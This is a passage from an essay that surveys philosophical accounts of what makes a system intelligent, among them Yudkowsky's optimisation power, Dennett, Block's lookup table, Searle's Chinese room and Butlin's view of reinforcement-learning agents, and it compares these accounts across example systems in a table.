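The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how well a system achieves its goals. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a ranking of possible outcomes and asks how likely a random choice would be to do at least as well:

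$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

Ten books can be arranged on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. If only alphabetical order is acceptable, achieving it takes about 21.8 bits of optimisation power. If one order in eight is acceptable, achieving one of those takes only 3 bits.

The measure applies to any process that produces improbable results. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Yudkowsky, treats human intelligence and natural selection as two cases of optimisation. But high optimisation power in one domain isn't enough for intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains.

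Efficiency matters because trying every possibility is usually the best method if resource use doesn't count, as a reader commented on *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. On this measure, natural selection is stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, which nobody can yet build. It needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Gradient descent would also get some credit, because the same rule finds rare and useful parameter settings for almost any task, but it needs vast amounts of data and computing.

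The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A rich person can get a beautiful house by hiring an architect. Dividing optimisation by the resources used partly answers this objection, since the client spent more money than the architect. However, the calculation needs a common unit for money, time, energy and data, and changing that unit can reverse the ranking of two systems.

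Hanson also noted that any behaviour is optimal for some set of preferences. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the lengths of descriptions. If a coin gives a random-looking sequence of 30 heads and tails, saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence takes as many bits as listing it. "Deep Blue wants to win" is much shorter than a list of moves, and it lets an observer predict how a game will end even when nobody can predict the moves. Yudkowsky accepts that this test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might have no use for the idea that people have goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

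### Competence before comprehension

Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) explains how a process without understanding could produce a system that has it. In 1868, one of Darwin's critics complained that Darwin's theory implied you could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic summarised the theory correctly. He sees a similar idea in Alan Turing's work, which showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

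Daniel Dennett compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks very similar. No termite has a plan of the mound, while Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his design. But Gaudí's brain was made of neurons, which understand architecture no more than termites do. If Gaudí understood his church, then parts without comprehension can produce comprehension when organised in the right way.

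On Dennett's account, this happens in stages. The simplest creatures have fixed behaviour shaped by natural selection. Others try actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. More advanced creatures first test actions in an inner model, where a mistake won't kill them. People also think with words and other tools inherited from their culture. The network that kept choosing the left lever had learned by trial and error. The Sokoban network, which revises its route before it moves, comes closer to testing ideas in advance.

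Critics can reply that this doesn't show when competence becomes comprehension. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could add but incorrectly explained how it did so. Dennett denies that there is a sharp boundary, and compares the case to the evolution of mammals, in which some ancestors were neither clearly mammals nor clearly something else. On this view, comprehension consists of many abilities, such as explaining an idea, noticing mistakes and applying the idea elsewhere, and a system may have only some of them. Comprehension is then a matter of degree, but this doesn't establish how much a given model has. Dennett warned that people would overestimate how much their newest thinking tools comprehend and trust them too much.

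Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that prediction is the central ability in intelligence and is fundamental to life as well. He is therefore not surprised that training a network to predict text produces general abilities. He also describes an experiment in which functional behaviour appeared without any objective. He and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with short random programs that could rewrite themselves and each other, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and split it again. Eventually, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over.

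Agüera y Arcas's definition doesn't make a barometer intelligent for predicting storms, because it also requires a system to model and influence its own future, and a barometer can't influence the storm. But a network in pretraining doesn't influence the text it predicts either, which is Sutton's complaint. A defender could reply that prediction becomes action once the network is in use, because it then writes the words it predicts.

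### A machine that looks everything up

Some definitions count a machine as intelligent if it behaves as an intelligent person would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that such definitions "duck the question" of whether this behaviour shows intelligence in a machine. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block devised a lookup-table machine to show that a machine could behave this way without being intelligent.

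In Block's story, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. Each time the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all the lines so far and prints the one that follows. Every answer makes sense because a programmer thought of it beforehand. Block concludes that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

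No one could build this machine. If the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible sentences at each turn, a 20-turn conversation can go in 10⁶⁰ different ways, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block can reply that he was testing a definition, and that a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer in any imaginable case. This is a good reply to someone who claims that intelligence is just the ability to hold such a conversation, but it gives no reason to suspect that an actual machine is a lookup table.

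A language model can't be a lookup table, because there are far too many possible texts to store an answer for each. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens, so the model has to calculate its responses to new texts. Bennett argues that even a lookup table can predict accurately if it contains every example, so he judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns what caused the examples.

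A network that isn't a single giant lookup table might still combine thousands of shallow rules, or it might use a general method like the one for addition on a clock. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. He thought that chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding, and he compared the competition to build stronger ones to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. Someone who agrees with Block therefore can't tell from a model's proofs alone whether it is intelligent, and would want to know how much it relied on brute search to find them.

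### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules for matching shapes and passes symbols back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. A computer running the same program would do nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

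Searle later put the argument more formally, with three premises: programs manipulate symbols by their form, minds have thoughts with meaning, and manipulating form isn't sufficient for meaning. If all three are true, no program is sufficient for a mind. The Chinese room is meant to make the third premise convincing, and most replies to the argument attack that premise.

Searle denied that a machine could understand merely by running the right program. He held that machines can think, because people are biological machines, and that an artificial one might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. McCarthy overstates Searle's position when he summarises it as the view that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent.

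According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole room, including the rules and symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy replied elsewhere that this confuses Searle's mind with a process it carries out. When one computer simulates another, a fact about the first needn't be true of the second. Similarly, Searle could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. Bennett's view that thinking with pen and paper includes the pen and paper also supports treating the room as a whole.

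Intuition is a poor guide to Searle's Chinese room because the task is so large. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, Searle would need about 500 years to produce a single token. Dennett objected that the story convinces readers because it leads them to imagine something far simpler. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the argument to one about physics. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, but a man who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, because he moves it far too slowly. He would be wrong to conclude that light can't be electromagnetic.

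Supporters of the robot reply propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. That is true, but supporters think meaning lies in the connection between symbols and things, and the man's ignorance doesn't remove that connection. Another reply has the program simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes and valves, and again concluded that there was no understanding. His critics point out that single neurons don't understand Chinese either, even though the speaker does.

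These replies show that the story doesn't prove its crucial premise, but they don't prove that the whole room understands Chinese. The argument gives no reason to prefer reward to loss. Searle could carry out gradient descent by hand, changing the rules to reduce their errors on old Chinese conversations. People outside could instead send him a score for each answer, and he could change the rules to raise his scores. He wouldn't learn what the symbols mean in either case.

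### Goals of an organism's own

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that intelligence takes more than optimisation. In their view, organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep building and repairing themselves. A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart, so food matters to it even if no one has given it an objective. By contrast, an engineer chooses a program's objective, and the program loses nothing if it fails.

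They also argue that organisms can find new uses for things in a way that no algorithm can match. An engine block can be used as a paperweight, as the chassis of a tractor, or to crack coconuts with its hard corners. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what someone is trying to do and what else is at hand. They say a program can search only the possibilities that its designers' description of the world allows. In a 2024 paper, Jaeger and other colleagues add that deciding what is relevant in an open-ended world can't be an algorithm.

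Sutton draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no agent can know it completely in advance. He therefore thinks a machine has to keep learning. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think more learning of the same kind won't be enough, because the system must also find new ways to describe its world.

The new inequality in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is only weak evidence against their argument, because mathematics has fixed rules for what counts as a correct step. A household robot would be much stronger evidence if it regularly solved problems by using objects in ways that appeared nowhere in its design or training.

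The requirement that a system maintain itself may explain why living things have goals, but it's unclear what it adds to thinking once a system has a goal. A person and a machine trying to prove the same theorem have to solve the same problem, although only the person has to stay alive. Jaeger and Roli can reply that the person chose the theorem because it mattered to them. This is a reason to deny that the machine has interests, but not obviously a reason to deny that it can reason.

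### Can reward make a system an agent?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning aren't. Both kinds of system learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs, but only in reinforcement learning does training also depend on how an output affects later inputs. Systems trained this way therefore learn to use those effects to do well over a whole episode.

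Suppose a customer writes that a printer has stopped working. A model rewarded for solving the problem may learn to ask which light is flashing. The question doesn't fix the printer, but the customer's answer lets the model give better advice on the next turn, so training reinforces asking it. A model trained on old support conversations may ask the same question because the staff, who had learned from its consequences, often asked it.

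In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Butlin adds that systems which also use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. He doesn't require them to be alive.

Patel would reject such a sharp division. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) argues that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning, and in a Dwarkesh Podcast transcript he calls imitation reinforcement learning in which "the episode is a token long". His argument has mathematical support, since any supervised task can be rewritten as a one-step reward problem. But a system cannot influence later inputs in an episode that ends after one token, and by Butlin's criterion that influence is what makes a system an agent.

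This is the best argument for a difference in kind between the two sorts of training, but the difference doesn't exactly match the division between reward and loss. The ImageNet classifier that learned from rewards for right guesses wouldn't be an agent, because its guesses had no effect on the next photograph. A system that acts over many steps and is trained on its successful attempts with an ordinary supervised loss could be an agent, because its success depends on how its earlier actions affected its later situation.

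Butlin's criterion has a puzzling consequence if it depends on how a system learned. In principle, a network trained by imitation and another trained by reward could end up with identical parameters. They would then behave identically, yet the criterion would count only one as an agent. A defender can compare this with biology. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped ancestors survive, and an exact copy formed by chance would have no such history. That may be a good way to use the word "function", but the difference in history doesn't matter for predicting what the networks will do.

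Critics can also object that the reward still comes from an engineer. Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers both a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations and one that expresses a designer's preferences, so the mathematics of reward can't show whose goal it is. People didn't choose their liking for sugar either, so a goal that comes from outside can still be a person's own. Jaeger and Roli would answer that sugar keeps a person alive, while a model gains nothing it needs from its reward.

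### The same cases under each requirement

The table applies each requirement to six cases. Several of the entries follow from the requirement itself, because its defenders didn't discuss the case.

| System | Achieving goals | Competence and comprehension | The right process | Meaning | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | One simple competence | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | Powerful but very inefficient | Great competence, no comprehension | Probably not | No | No |
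| Gradient descent | Works on many tasks, at great cost | Great competence, no comprehension | Probably not | No | No |
| Lookup table | High on results, very low on efficiency | Its makers did the comprehending | No | No | No |
| Model trained only on prediction | Sutton says no, Patel says yes | Some comprehension, by degrees | Depends on its mechanism | No, if Searle is right | No |
| The same model after reward training | Yes, at least in mathematics | Possibly more | Depends on its mechanism | No, if Searle is right | Butlin: can be an agent; Jaeger and Roli: no |

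People who otherwise agree that achieving goals is enough for intelligence disagree about the lookup table. Legg and Hutter would rate a successful table highly, while Yudkowsky also considers the resources it uses. McCarthy's definition could exclude it, since looking up an answer takes hardly any computation.

Training by reward matters most clearly for requirements for intelligence that mention goals. If intelligence requires a certain process, reward training matters only if it changes that process. On Searle's view, it doesn't matter at all.

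### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Two people could agree on everything a system does and everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Most disputes about thermostats are like this. Both sides know how a thermostat works, and no experiment would show that McCarthy's supporters were wrong to call it slightly intelligent. The argument over whether next-word prediction is a goal is partly the same kind of dispute, because Patel agreed with Sutton that it isn't a goal about the external world.

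Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out whether a network calculates its answers or looks them up, and whether a model trained only on prediction chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman make a claim about what algorithms can't do, and building a sufficiently resourceful robot could refute it. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that rely on human knowledge, and their future performance will show whether he is right.

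Searle's position fits neither group easily. He believed there is a fact about whether the room understands Chinese, and that no test of its behaviour could reveal it. Dennett held that explaining all of a system's abilities leaves no further fact about whether it understands. They disagreed about what understanding is, so neither more data nor an agreed definition of the word would have settled it.

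A disagreement about what a word means can still be worth having. Chen applies an approach of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposed definition of a vague everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. A good definition should be close to ordinary use, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it helps scientists state general laws. For example, people once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because more general statements are true of the animals it covers.

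Carnap found that people who argued about the meaning of "probability" were using two different concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. Neither could replace the other. "Intelligence" may need a similar division. Power to achieve goals, efficiency in learning, understanding and agency usually occur together in people, so one word has been enough to cover them all.

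Some practical questions can be answered without a better definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization* that the harm or benefit from a powerful AI depends on its ability to steer events towards outcomes it ranks highly, whether or not people call it "really intelligent". Whether switching the machine off wrongs it depends less on that ability than on whether it has interests that could be harmed.
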